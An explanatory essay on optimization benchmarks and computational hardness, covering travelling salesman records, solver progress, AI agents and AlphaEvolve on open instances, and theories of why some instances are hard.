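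The current record is from October 2025, when Yuichi Nagata shortened the tour by 44 meters. The tour is now 7,515,756 km long and at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum, so no other tour could save more than about 3,538 km. The possible saving is probably much smaller. People have kept searching for 14 years and shortened the 2011 tour by only 22 km, while nobody has published a better lower bound since 2007. For the Korean and Japanese instances, the best known tours turned out to be optimal, and the remaining gap existed only because the lower bound was too low. Those instances are much smaller, though, and the record holders use related methods that might all miss the same improvements.

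Some larger tours have much smaller gaps. A tour of 2,079,471 stars is at most 213.4 parsecs, or 0.00074%, longer than the shortest possible tour. For 1.33 billion stars, the gap is about 0.37%.

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The University of Waterloo's *PJH17845* lists a chip instance with only 17,845 points as open, although its best known tour, at 48,092 units, is only nine units longer than the lower bound. In the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of Japan*, a tour of 752 convenience stores took Concorde 3.5 seconds on one processor core, while a driving tour of 1,204 roadside stations took 3.7 days.

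### Integer programming

Airlines and factories rarely face a pure traveling salesman problem. They have their own rules about shifts, capacities and deadlines, so they often describe the task as an *integer program*. An integer program has a quantity to minimize, a list of linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers, such as the number of crews on a flight. General solvers also use branch and cut. They drop the whole-number requirement to get a bound, add cutting planes and branch. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, stops by default when the gap reaches 0.01%, so many of its users get near-optimal solutions without asking for a proof of exact optimality.

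Thorsten Koch, Timo Berthold and colleagues measured how much faster these solvers became in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). Hardware became about 20 times faster, and better algorithms made integer programming about 50 times faster, for a combined factor of about 1,000. For linear programs without whole-number variables, better algorithms gave a speed-up of about nine times. These figures are averages, and the speed-ups varied widely between instances. The averages also understate the progress, because a speed-up can be measured only on instances that the old solvers could finish. Newer solvers needed only seconds for many instances that the old ones couldn't solve in any reasonable time.

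A thousandfold speed-up over two decades is a doubling about every two years. More than half of those doublings came from better algorithms, so an organization with the same computers but better software could gain a great deal.

Researchers compare solvers on MIPLIB, a public library of integer programs that counts an instance as "easy" if at least one leading solver can finish it within an hour. In September 2026, ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* selected 148 MIPLIB instances with at most 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. In preliminary tests that included some commercial solvers, no solver succeeded on all of them, and every solver succeeded on some that others failed on. A company whose solver fails on an instance may therefore gain more from trying another solver than from buying a faster computer.

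Improving a solver is slow because researchers have to program, debug and tune each new idea before they can benchmark it. *Agentic MIP Research* (Xu, Zhou and Pokutta, 2026) proposes shortening that cycle with AI agents that write, check and evaluate add-ons for SCIP, a strong open-source solver.

### Satisfiability and vehicle routing

A satisfiability instance has no optimality gap, because the answer is yes or no. Progress means solving more formulas within a time limit, which is 5,000 seconds in the main track of the annual SAT Competition. Modern solvers guess a variable's value, work out what follows, and go back when they reach a contradiction. They also add a clause that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it. For *The SAT Museum* (2023), Armin Biere and colleagues ran leading solvers from three decades on the same modern hardware. The newer ones solved far more formulas,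 so faster computers alone don't explain the progress.

Solvers have had their largest successes on problems that seem impossible if one counts the options. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can color the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² have the same color. There are 2^7825 colorings, and their solver showed in about two days, on 800 processor cores, that none works. Yet a standard solver can fail to refute a formula stating that 50 pigeons fit into 49 holes, one per hole, because its method of reasoning needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas.

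In *vehicle routing*, a planner divides deliveries among several vans with limited capacity and chooses the order of each van's stops. Exact methods work well at small sizes. In 2021, Eduardo Queiroga and colleagues solved 10,000 instances with 100 customers each to proven optimality, so that others could test learned solvers against true optima.

On a standard set of 100 vehicle-routing instances with between 100 and 1,000 customers, Thibaut Vidal's *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP* (2022) came within 0.11% of the best known solutions on average. It keeps a population of plans, combines pairs of them and improves the results by local search. Google's free OR-Tools software was about 4% behind in the same comparison. These gaps are measured against known solutions rather than bounds on the optimum, so they could miss improvements that nobody has found. They do show that switching from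 common free software to a specialized solver can improve solutions by several percent, which is likely much more than any further improvement still possible.

### Small instances with large gaps

The *quadratic assignment problem* is to assign facilities to locations so as to minimize a total that depends on where each pair of facilities goes. A hospital, for example, might want departments that exchange many patients to be close together, so the best wing for surgery depends on where radiology goes. A relaxation that allows fractional placements can average over these pairwise effects, so its bound on the optimum is often weak.

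In 2021 a team led by Koichi Fujii reported the first exact solution of tai30a, a benchmark instance with only 30 facilities, using software that can run on more than 100,000 processor cores. For tai35a, which has 35 facilities, the QAPLIB benchmark library lists a solution with an objective value of 2,422,002 and a lower bound of 2,216,627, a gap of 8.5%. That bound dates from the 2000s, and a newer relaxation might give a much better one. Heuristics repeatedly find the same best solution on such instances, so the listed solution may well be optimal.

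*Job-shop scheduling* is the task of running jobs through machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Each job has to visit the machines in its own fixed order, and a machine can handle only one job at a time. An instance with ten jobs and ten machines, published in 1963, remained unsolved until Jacques Carlier and Éric Pinson solved it in 1989. When Jelke van Hoorn compiled the known results in 2018, the best known schedule for an instance with 30 jobs and 20 machines took 2,005 time units, and the lower bound was 1,906, which left a gap of 4.9%.

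MIPLIB also has open instances of modest size. In 2024 it listed one with 3,243 variables. The table compares the results so far. The vehicle routing figure is the average distance from the best known solutions, and the others are gaps to a proven bound.

| Problem | Instance size | Gap | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveling salesman, chip | 85,900 points | 0 | 2006 |
| Traveling salesman, Korean bars | 81,998 stops | 0 | 2025 |
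| Traveling salesman, world | 1,904,711 places | 0.0471% | 2025 tour, 2007 bound |
| Traveling salesman, stars | 2,079,471 stars | 0.00074% | undated |
| Traveling salesman, stars | 1,331,906,450 stars | 0.37% | undated |
| Vehicle routing | 100 to 1,000 customers | 0.11% | 2022 |
| Quadratic assignment | 30 facilities | 0 | 2021 |
| Quadratic assignment | 35 facilities | 8.5% | 2000s bound |
| Job-shop scheduling | 30 jobs, 20 machines | 4.9% | 2018 |

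### AI agents on open instances

In November 2026, AI agents began to close benchmark instances that general solvers had left open for years. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave each open problem to a single agent running OpenAI's model, with instructions to find and prove the best bounds it could and to design algorithms for that particular problem. The agents wrote their own heuristics, tree searches and proofs, and used open-source linear programming solvers for parts of the work. They took about 30 minutes on average.

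Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) gives the results for five MIPLIB instances.

| Instance | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | Proved optimality | 11 minutes |
| bppc6-06 | Proved optimality | 20 minutes |
| bab3 | Proved optimality | 34 minutes |
| momentum3 | Better solution and tighter bound | 150 minutes |
| comp12-2idx | No improvement | 150 minutes |

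The packing instance bppc6-06 shows that an open instance may have no room for improvement. In December 2019, Gurobi found a solution with a value of 208 after about 11 hours on 48 processor threads. The agent later proved that no better solution exists. The instance had been open for seven years, although only the proof of optimality was missing.

On other instances, the best known solutions could still be improved. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* lists ten open instances on which a local search program found better solutions than any known before, and MIPLIB's 2024 log records many more such improvements, including one for a timetable.

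Rybin's word "superhuman" is fair for the comparison he made, but that comparison favors the agents. A general solver has to handle every instance with one program, while each agent could spend its time on a single instance and write code that exploits its structure. A team of specialists writing custom code for one instance would be a fairer comparison, but they could hardly finish in half an hour. The agents could also search the internet, and the optimum for a small number of the problems had already appeared in the literature. Even so, the agents change what an ordinary company can expect, since few could afford to commission a custom algorithm for every difficult schedule.

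Rybin also reports that Anthropic had obtained similar MIPLIB results two weeks earlier with 300 agents. But agents don't always beat classical software. In 2025 researchers in Berlin used the commercial solver FICO Xpress to improve on several records that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes algorithms, had set weeks before.

### Learned solvers

Researchers have also trained neural networks to solve optimization problems directly, rather than to write code that solves them. Some networks build a tour one stop at a time. Others estimate how likely each leg is to belong to the shortest tour and pass these estimates to a search program. On tours of 100 random stops, good learned solvers come within about 0.1% of the optimum. But Concorde usually solves such instances exactly in less than a second, so learned solvers have little room to improve on it at this size.

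On tours of 10,000 random stops, learned solvers have done clearly worse than LKH. Wizwand's *Traveling Salesman Problem on TSP-10k*, a leaderboard that gathers published results automatically, listed these average tour lengths in February 2026.

| Method | Type | Longer than LKH-3's tour by |
|---|---|---|
| CADO | Learned, with two-leg swaps | 2.7% |
| DIFUSCO | Learned, with two-leg swaps | 3.1% |
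| SoftDist | Simple formula, with tree search | 3.1% |
| DIMES | Learned, with tree search | 4.0% |
| Farthest insertion | Simple classical rule | 12.3% |
| Attention model | Learned | 97.4% |

A separate Wizwand list from January has an entry 1.15% behind LKH-3. The attention model does poorly because it was trained on instances with up to 100 stops and tested on instances with 10,000. At that size it does far worse than a rule that a person could carry out by hand.

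The better results are partly due to the search rather than the network. Yifan Xia and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Search-Based Neural Approaches for Solving Large-Scale Traveling Salesman Problems* (2024). They kept the tree search but replaced the network's estimates with SoftDist, a formula that depends only on the distances between stops. SoftDist produced shorter tours than the trained DIMES network, as the table shows.

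Comparisons of running time have often been unfair to classical solvers. The 2022 paper on DIMES reports that LKH-3, with its default settings, took 8.8 hours on the 10,000-stop test set, which makes a network that finishes in minutes look attractive. With fewer trials, LKH-3 finished in under an hour, and its tours were about 0.03% longer. The networks also run on graphics processors, while LKH runs on ordinary ones. A learned solver can still be a good choice when a rough route is needed almost immediately, but none of these results supports using one to get closer to the optimum.

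Learning has helped more where the planner lacks information. Part of a 2022 vehicle routing competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, involved handling orders that arrived during the day. The winning team trained a neural network to estimate the value of delivering each order now instead of waiting for more orders nearby. A classical genetic search then planned the routes.

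## Why are some instances easy and others stubborn?

Solvers have found the shortest route visiting 81,998 bars, yet for an assignment problem with only 35 facilities, a benchmark library lists a gap of 8.5% between the best known solution and the best proven lower bound. NP-hardness is compatible with both because it concerns only the worst instances of a problem.

How hard an instance is depends largely on where it comes from. Instances from everyday work tend to have structure that a solver can exploit, and they may be easy even when large. Random instances lack that structure, and on some of them every known fast algorithm falls short of the optimum by a constant factor. Cipher designers build instances to be hard, and they can make the solution infeasible to find.

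### Few interacting parts

Suppose a university has to fit 64 exams into three time slots without a clash. There are 3^64 possible timetables, about 3 × 10³⁰. But if four of the exams are for large courses open to everyone, and the other 60 are split evenly among six departments whose students never take each other's courses, the problem is much smaller. A program can try all 81 ways to place the four shared exams and, for each one, handle the departments separately, checking at most 59,049 timetables for each department's ten exams. A laptop can do the resulting 29 million or so checks in seconds.

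Each extra shared exam triples the work, while each extra department only adds a fixed amount. *Parameterized complexity* is the study of how running time depends on both the instance's size *n* and a second number *k*, the *parameter*. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time *f*(*k*) · *n*^*c*, where the constant *c* doesn't depend on *k*. The function *f* may grow exponentially, but a large instance is still easy if *k* is small. Here *k* is the number of shared exams and *f*(*k*) is 3^*k*, as long as the departments stay small.

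Not every parameter helps this much. For the known algorithms that find *k* mutual friends among *n* people, the running time has *k* in the exponent of *n*, so even a group of 20 is hard to find in a large network. The planner also has to notice the structure, since the four shared exams aren't marked in a list of 64 exams and their clashes.

### A little noise

The *simplex method*, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, solves linear programs. A linear program's constraints enclose a many-sided solid with one dimension per variable, and some corner is optimal. The method moves from corner to neighboring corner, improving the objective, until no neighbor is better. It usually needs few steps. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a distorted cube on which a standard version of the method visits every corner. With 50 variables, the cube has about 10¹⁵ corners.

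Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, explained why people don't run into such instances by accident. They imagine an opponent who picks the worst possible linear program, after which small random errors change every number in it. The *smoothed complexity* is the expected running time for the opponent's best choice:

max over *x* of E[*T*(*x* + σ*g*)].

Here *x* is the opponent's program, *T* is the running time, *g* is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ is the size of the errors. If σ is zero, this is the ordinary worst case. If σ is very large, the errors outweigh the opponent's choice, and this becomes the average running time over random programs. Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method's smoothed complexity is polynomial in the program's size and 1/σ.

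The shadow-vertex simplex method follows the outline of the two-dimensional shadow cast by the solid that the problem's constraints define. A convex outline turns through 360° in total, so it can have a huge number of corners only if most of the turns are tiny, and noise makes tiny turns rare.

The first smoothed-analysis bound for the simplex method was too large to explain the method's actual speed. It was proportional to σ^(−30) *d*^55 *n*^86 for *d* variables, *n* constraints and noise level σ. With 10 variables and 20 constraints, that exceeds 10¹⁶⁰ even before the noise term. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reduced the bound to about σ^(−1/2) *d*^(11/4) (log *n*)^(7/4) steps. Halving the noise multiplies the new bound by 1.4, compared with about a billion for the old one.

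*Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* (2018) lists similar results for other methods, including local search with two-leg swaps for the traveling salesman problem. This search can take exponentially many swaps on contrived maps but only polynomially many after noise is added, though it still ends at a local optimum.

The same paper mentions a theorem about problems made up of yes-or-no choices. For these problems, noise makes the true optimum easy to find exactly when some algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers themselves, rather than in how many digits they have. Knapsack qualifies, because its table has one entry per possible total fee. The traveling salesman problem doesn't, unless P = NP, because it is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2. Noise therefore helps when the difficulty depends on exact digits, but not when it comes from how the choices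 fit together.

### Distance from a threshold

Random formulas show how the difficulty of a problem can change with a single number. In a random 3-SAT formula, each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. Every clause excludes one eighth of all assignments, so a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses has 2^*n* · (7/8)^*m* satisfying assignments on average. The table gives this average for 100 variables.

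| Clauses per variable | Average number of satisfying assignments | Typical formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 trillion | Satisfiable |
| 4.26 | 250,000 | About equally likely to be satisfiable or not |
| 6 | 0.00002 | Unsatisfiable |

In the middle row, the average is high only because some formulas have an enormous number of solutions, while roughly half have none.

As *n* grows, the change from almost always satisfiable to almost never becomes abrupt, like water freezing, and physicists call it a *phase transition*. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, puts the threshold at about 4.26 clauses per variable and describes experiments in which solving times peaked sharply near it. Well below the threshold, a search finds a solution easily. Well above it, contradictions appear after the solver has set only a few variables. Near it, a solver may set most of the variables before a wrong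 early choice leads to a contradiction.

For longer clauses, random formulas become hard to solve well before the threshold. If each clause has *K* variables and *K* is large, solutions exist up to about 2^*K* · ln 2 clauses per variable, but the best known fast algorithms work only up to about (2^*K*/*K*) · ln *K*. For *K* = 20, these expressions give roughly 727,000 and 157,000. Between the two, a random formula almost certainly has solutions, but nobody knows a fast way to find one.

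These numbers apply only to random formulas. A formula from chip design can have 4.26 clauses per variable and still be easy to solve, because its clauses follow the layout of a circuit.

### Cliques in a random network

*Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (Gamarnik, 2025) describes a club in which each pair of members is friends with probability 1/2. The task is to find the largest group of mutual friends. A simple way to build a group is to admit any member, then any friend of that member, then any friend of both, and so on. Each admission roughly halves the remaining candidates, so in a club of *n* members they run out after about log₂ *n* admissions, or about 20 in a club of a million.

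Much larger groups exist. The average number of groups of size *x* is the number of ways to choose *x* members times 2^(−*x*(*x*−1)/2), the probability that they are all friends. With a million members, this gives about 130 groups of 33 but only 0.0005 groups of 34, so the largest group almost certainly has 33 members. As the club grows, the largest size approaches 2 log₂ *n*, twice what the simple method finds.

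In 1976 Richard Karp challenged researchers to find a polynomial-time algorithm that finds cliques in random networks larger than log₂ *n* by some fixed percentage, however small. The problem is still open, according to *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (Le, Pavan and colleagues, 2026). The theorem that Clique is NP-hard to approximate doesn't explain why nobody has found one, because it concerns the hardest networks, and nobody has shown that random networks are as hard.

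Extra computing time helps a little. Once the group in the club of a million has 20 members, about one candidate is left on average, and each new member halves that number. The chance of adding four more members is therefore about 1 in 64, and the chance of adding ten more is about 1 in 35 trillion. A program can start again with different random choices until it succeeds. Le and colleagues prove that a method of this kind finds a group of size (1 + η) log₂ *n* in time of about *n*^((η²/2) log₂ *n*), while the best earlier method took about *n*^((1/2) log₂ *n*) for any group noticeably larger than log₂ *n*. By the odds above, a planner who can find groups of 24 would need several hundred times more computing power to find groups of 26.

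Someone could also hide a large group in the club by making all its members friends with one another. Known fast algorithms can find the hidden group if its size is at least on the order of √*n*, which is 1,000 here. For much smaller groups, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time algorithm. Yet a hidden group of 100 would be three times as large as any natural one, so anyone who found it would recognize it at once. Researchers now assume that this task is hard and use that assumption to show that other statistical problems are hard too.

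### The overlap gap property

A problem has the *overlap gap property* if any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different. Gamarnik illustrates it with the task of dividing items into two groups of nearly equal weight.

A dispatcher who has to divide 100 parcels with random weights between two vans can do it in 2^100 ways. A division is "good" here if its two loads are so nearly equal that a random division would do as well with probability 2^(−80). About 2^20 divisions, or a million, are good. We can see how similar they are by counting the pairs of divisions that differ in exactly *k* parcels. The number of such pairs is 2^100 times the number of ways to choose *k* parcels from 100, and both divisions in a pair are good with probability about 2^(−160). The average number of good pairs is therefore 0.006 for *k* = 13 and more than 400 for *k* = 20. Two different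 good divisions almost never differ in fewer than 14 parcels, so a program that moves a few parcels at a time can't get from one to another without passing through worse ones.

(No dispatcher would care. The best known fast algorithm leaves a difference that is exponentially larger than the optimum, but both are far too small to affect a van.)

The property blocks every *stable* algorithm, meaning one whose answer changes only slightly when the instance does. For example, any two near-optimal groups in a random network might share either more than 60% or less than 40% of their members, even if one group comes from a slightly altered network.

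1. Run the algorithm on a random network and record its answer.
2. Decide one link afresh by chance, run the algorithm again, and repeat until every link is new.
3. The first answer overlaps 100% with itself. The final network is unrelated to the first one, so a near-optimal answer there overlaps less than 40% with the first answer.
4. If each change shifts the answer by at most 1%, the overlap must at some point be between 40% and 60%. No near-optimal answer has such an overlap, so the algorithm has failed on at least one of these networks.

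Researchers first applied this argument to finding large groups of unlinked nodes in sparse random networks. According to *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Common Induced Subgraphs* (2026), David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan proved that local algorithms, which decide about each node from its neighborhood alone, can't get beyond about 85% of the optimum. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág then lowered the limit to half, which simple algorithms reach. Gamarnik says later proofs cover several much broader families of stable algorithms. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) extends the approach to a quantum version of Max-Cut.

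The simple method for the club isn't stable, since one changed friendship early on can alter every later admission. But it is an *online* algorithm, meaning it can consider the members one at a time and accept or reject each permanently, based only on their friendships with those already considered. Gamarnik, Eren Kızıldağ and Lutz Warnke proved that no such algorithm beats half the optimum. Dhawan, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Phase Transition for Large Independent Sets in Dense Hypergraphs*, extended the result to networks whose links join three or more nodes, where the limit is a different fraction. That limit holds however much computation the algorithm uses for each decision, so greater intelligence wouldn't help, but waiting to see the whole network might.

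The overlap gap property doesn't prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) shows that finding the shortest path between two points in a random network also has the property, yet navigation software routinely solves shortest-path problems. Closing one road can make a completely different route the shortest, so an algorithm that always finds the shortest path can't be stable. For cliques, the property therefore gives researchers a reason to look for unstable algorithms, but leaves open whether a fast one exists.

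### A random problem without a gap

Suppose a host must seat *n* guests at two tables, and every pair of guests has a random score, positive if they like each other and negative if they don't. The host wants to maximize the total score of the pairs who sit together minus the total score of the pairs who sit apart. This is the *Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model*, which physicists use to study disordered magnets called spin glasses. In their units, the optimum is about 0.763 per guest for large *n*. A standard relaxation-based method reaches 0.637, or 83% of that.

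*Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gives an algorithm that gets within any chosen fraction ε of the optimum on nearly all large random instances. It runs in time *C*(ε) · *n*², where *C*(ε) depends only on ε. But under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum when the scores are arbitrary rather than random.

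The algorithm starts with every guest halfway between the tables. It then takes many small steps, each improving the score and at right angles to the earlier steps, until the guests have almost settled at one table or the other. This works if near-optimal seatings exist with every degree of overlap, because the path then never meets a gap. Physicists had long believed that such seatings exist, but Montanari had to assume it. His precise assumption was about the *Parisi measure*, which describes how much near-optimal solutions overlap.

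*Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026) proved that assumption, so Montanari's guarantee now holds unconditionally. *FRSB in the SK spin glass* (Chen, 2026), a manuscript that ChatGPT 5.6 wrote, proved the corresponding statement for the optimum itself. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof that the quantum algorithm QAOA also reaches the optimum. *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ∼0.76 SK-model ground state free energy* (2025) presents another, practical method that comes very close to the optimum.

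A small change to the problem brings the gap back. Gamarnik explains that if the random scores belong to groups of four guests instead of pairs, stable algorithms can't get arbitrarily close to the optimum. You can't tell whether algorithms can find near-optimal solutions to a random problem just from how complicated it seems.

### Instances built to be hard

A cipher is useful only if nearly every key is hard to find. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, so cryptographers can't rely on it and need problems that are hard on random instances. For certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that an algorithm for random instances would also solve the worst ones. Nobody has proved anything similar for cliques.

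Cryptographers have other advantages over nature. They can create a problem together with its answer, for example by multiplying two large primes and publishing only the product. They can also choose a problem size that makes exhaustive search impractical. A machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Finally, they can make nearly correct answers useless. A route 1% longer than the shortest is still good, but with a well-designed cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish and gives no hint that the other 127 bits are right.

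However, no one has proved that any practical cipher of this kind is secure, and a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems would break them all. People trust ciphers because experts have tried to break them and failed. AI systems now search for weaknesses too. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on a search in which its model Claude Mythos Preview found cryptographic weaknesses.

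Attackers usually have easier options than solving the hard problem. If a 128-bit key comes from a password of eight lowercase letters, there are only about 209 billion possible passwords, and trying them all takes three and a half minutes at a billion guesses per second. An attacker can also read a message before the sender encrypts it, steal the key from a laptop, or infer it from the sounds or radio signals a computer gives off. The software, hardware and people around a cipher offer far more opportunities for mistakes than the cipher itself, which is small and precisely specified, and a single mistake can let an attacker in.

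In an online debate from about 2016, a complexity theorist posting as lazygraduatestudent argued that encryption could keep even a superintelligence from reading human messages. If two people communicated over a wire using devices that only edit and encrypt text, an eavesdropper would have to break the cipher or get physical access to a device. Gwern Branwen replied that people make mistakes implementing ciphers and can't reliably prevent physical access, and that the US National Security Agency routinely bypasses encryption by hacking the computers at either end. Neither expected the cipher itself to fail, but they disagreed about whether people could secure everything else. That question also matters for Keith Adams's proposal to confine AI with hard problems.

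## By how much does AI beat the best human solutions?

An AI system can't beat the best human solution by more than the gap between that solution and the optimum, which depends on how hard people have already tried. People who sketch a delivery route by eye leave room to improve it by several percent. A team that spends months on one instance with specialized software may leave none, as with the tour of 81,998 Korean bars. Interpreting a comparison between AI and people therefore requires knowing which people took part, what tools they had and how long they worked.

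### Routes drawn by hand

In 1996 the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave people sheets with 10 or 20 points and asked them to draw the shortest round trip through them. Their errors were about a tenth as large as those of three well-known heuristics, and the best human tours were on average within 0.75% of the optimum. When another researcher later used the same sheets, the average tour was 2.7% longer than the optimum with 10 points and 8.2% longer with 20. Nobody seemed to have a special talent for the task, since people who did well on one sheet were no more likely than others to do well on the next.

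Geometry explains part of this success. A rubber band stretched around all the points would touch the outermost ones. The shortest tour visits those points in the order they lie along the band, because any other order makes the tour cross itself, and removing a crossing always shortens a tour. People tend to follow this outline without being told to, so they only have to decide where to fit in the points inside it. MacGregor and Ormerod found that difficulty depended on the number of inside points rather than the total.

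When people draw traveling salesperson tours through up to 120 points, their tours are usually within about 12% of the optimum. Experiments reported in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* show that the average drawing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. *Vaximap*, a paper on a tool that plans vaccination visits to housebound patients, uses such data on human performance to estimate how much driving the tool saves compared with routes drawn by hand. Most of the tool's routes had at most 25 patients, and for these the estimated saving was under 5%.

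People can improve their tours by trying again. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) told 28 participants the length of each tour they drew and let them try as often as they liked. Later tours were shorter, and participants were more likely to keep a leg that belonged to the optimal tour than one that didn't. After many attempts, however, they became worse at telling good legs from bad ones.

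The skill doesn't carry over to the very similar task of drawing the longest tour. In *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”* (Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod, 2006), people given this task did worse than a program that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. A planner who relies on intuition may therefore be close to the optimum on one problem and far from it on another, where AI has more room to improve on the planner's solution.

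### Programming contests

In a heuristic programming contest, competitors write programs for the same optimization problem, and each program must find good solutions within a short time limit. The organizers run the programs on many instances and score the quality of the solutions. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs the best-known series and invites about a dozen top competitors to its annual World Tour Finals.

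In July 2025 a system from OpenAI took part in the heuristic final. It led for much of the ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI's system, a lead of 9.5%. Dębiak's higher score shows that the system's solutions could still be improved, but the 9.5% doesn't measure how much closer his were to any optimum, because the organizers choose a new scoring formula for each problem.

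A month earlier, the Tokyo company Sakana AI had introduced ALE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 past AtCoder problems. Its agent, ALE-Agent, came 21st among about 1,000 participants in a regular contest that spring and won a contest in December 2025. Sakana AI reports that in the December contest the agent beat 804 human participants and that it spent $1,300 on computing.

According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's agent easily beat the human contestants in the two-day heuristic contest at the July 2026 World Tour Finals, even though the organizers picked a problem that should have favored people. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) had offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who won the contest and beat the agent. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the agent's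 score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

The finals also have an algorithm division, where programs must solve problems exactly and efficiently. OpenAI did not compete in it in 2025. In 2026 its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). One problem took the system about three hours, and another took longer.

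Dębiak's estimate is more informative than the points because it measures the lead in time. A lead of a few days of expert work matters a great deal when everyone must decide by tomorrow, but much less for a chip that takes two years to design, because a human team could spend the extra days. Contest results also compare AI with what one person can do in a day or two, not with the best solution people have found. Testing whether AI can beat long-standing records requires problems that people have worked on for years.

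### How evolutionary program search works

Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply small matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. It learned by playing a game in which each move added one multiplication to the method. DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) used similar training to find short sequences of processor instructions for sorting. Its routines were up to 70% faster on very short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

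These systems were hard to reuse on other problems. FunSearch (2023) was more general because it used a language model to write programs and kept the ones that scored best. But it could rewrite only one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts. On problems from several past rounds of Hash Code, a programming contest, FunSearch improved a human-written solution enough that it would have beaten the top teams.

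Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, and thousands of attempts are often enough.

1. A user supplies an *evaluator*, which is code that gives every candidate program a score, and a simple starting program. The user marks the parts of the program that may change.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with some others that may contain useful ideas.
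3. It sends these programs and their scores to a language model, with any background the user has provided, and asks for a change to the parent.
4. It applies the change and runs the new program on easy tests first, so that it doesn't waste much computing on bad ideas.
5. It saves promising programs in the database with their scores, then returns to step 2.

The database keeps a variety of programs because a program with a mediocre score may contain an idea that becomes useful later. When Novikov and colleagues removed this evolutionary process and gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse.

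For many problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for solutions, rather than evolving the solution itself. Suppose the task is to arrange 593 equal balls in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central ball and none overlap. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far. The evaluator adds up the overlaps, and an arrangement succeeds when the total is practically zero. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of arrangements. Early programs tend to make large changes, and later ones make fine adjustments.

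### The size of the gains

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20%, and did worse on about 5%. Many of the matched solutions are probably already optimal. The table shows some results from mathematics and from Google's computers.

| Task | Previous best | AlphaEvolve | Improvement |
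|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in Google's data centers | Rule in use | New rule | 0.7% of all computing capacity |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | Experts' rule | New rule | 23% faster |
| Attention code for running a large model | Compiler's code | Edited code | 32% faster |
| Multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices | 23 multiplications | 23 | None |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 | 2.0% |
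| Multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix | 66 multiplications | 63 | 4.5% |
| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | 0.17% |
| Side of a hexagon that holds 12 unit hexagons | 4.000 | 3.942 | 1.45% |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a unit square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 0.07% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | Under 0.001% |

The data-center rule is short enough to work through by hand. For each machine that could take a job, it divides the processors the job needs by the processors free, and does the same for memory. It then adds four numbers: the two fractions, the first divided by the second, and the second divided by the first. The machine with the lowest total gets the job.

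Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so both fractions are 0.5 and the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3. Machine B has 16 processors and 10 GB free, so its fractions are 0.125 and 0.8 and the total is about 7.5. The rule assigns the job to A, which then has room for exactly one more such job. On B, the job would leave 14 processors with only 2 GB of memory between them, and few jobs could use them.

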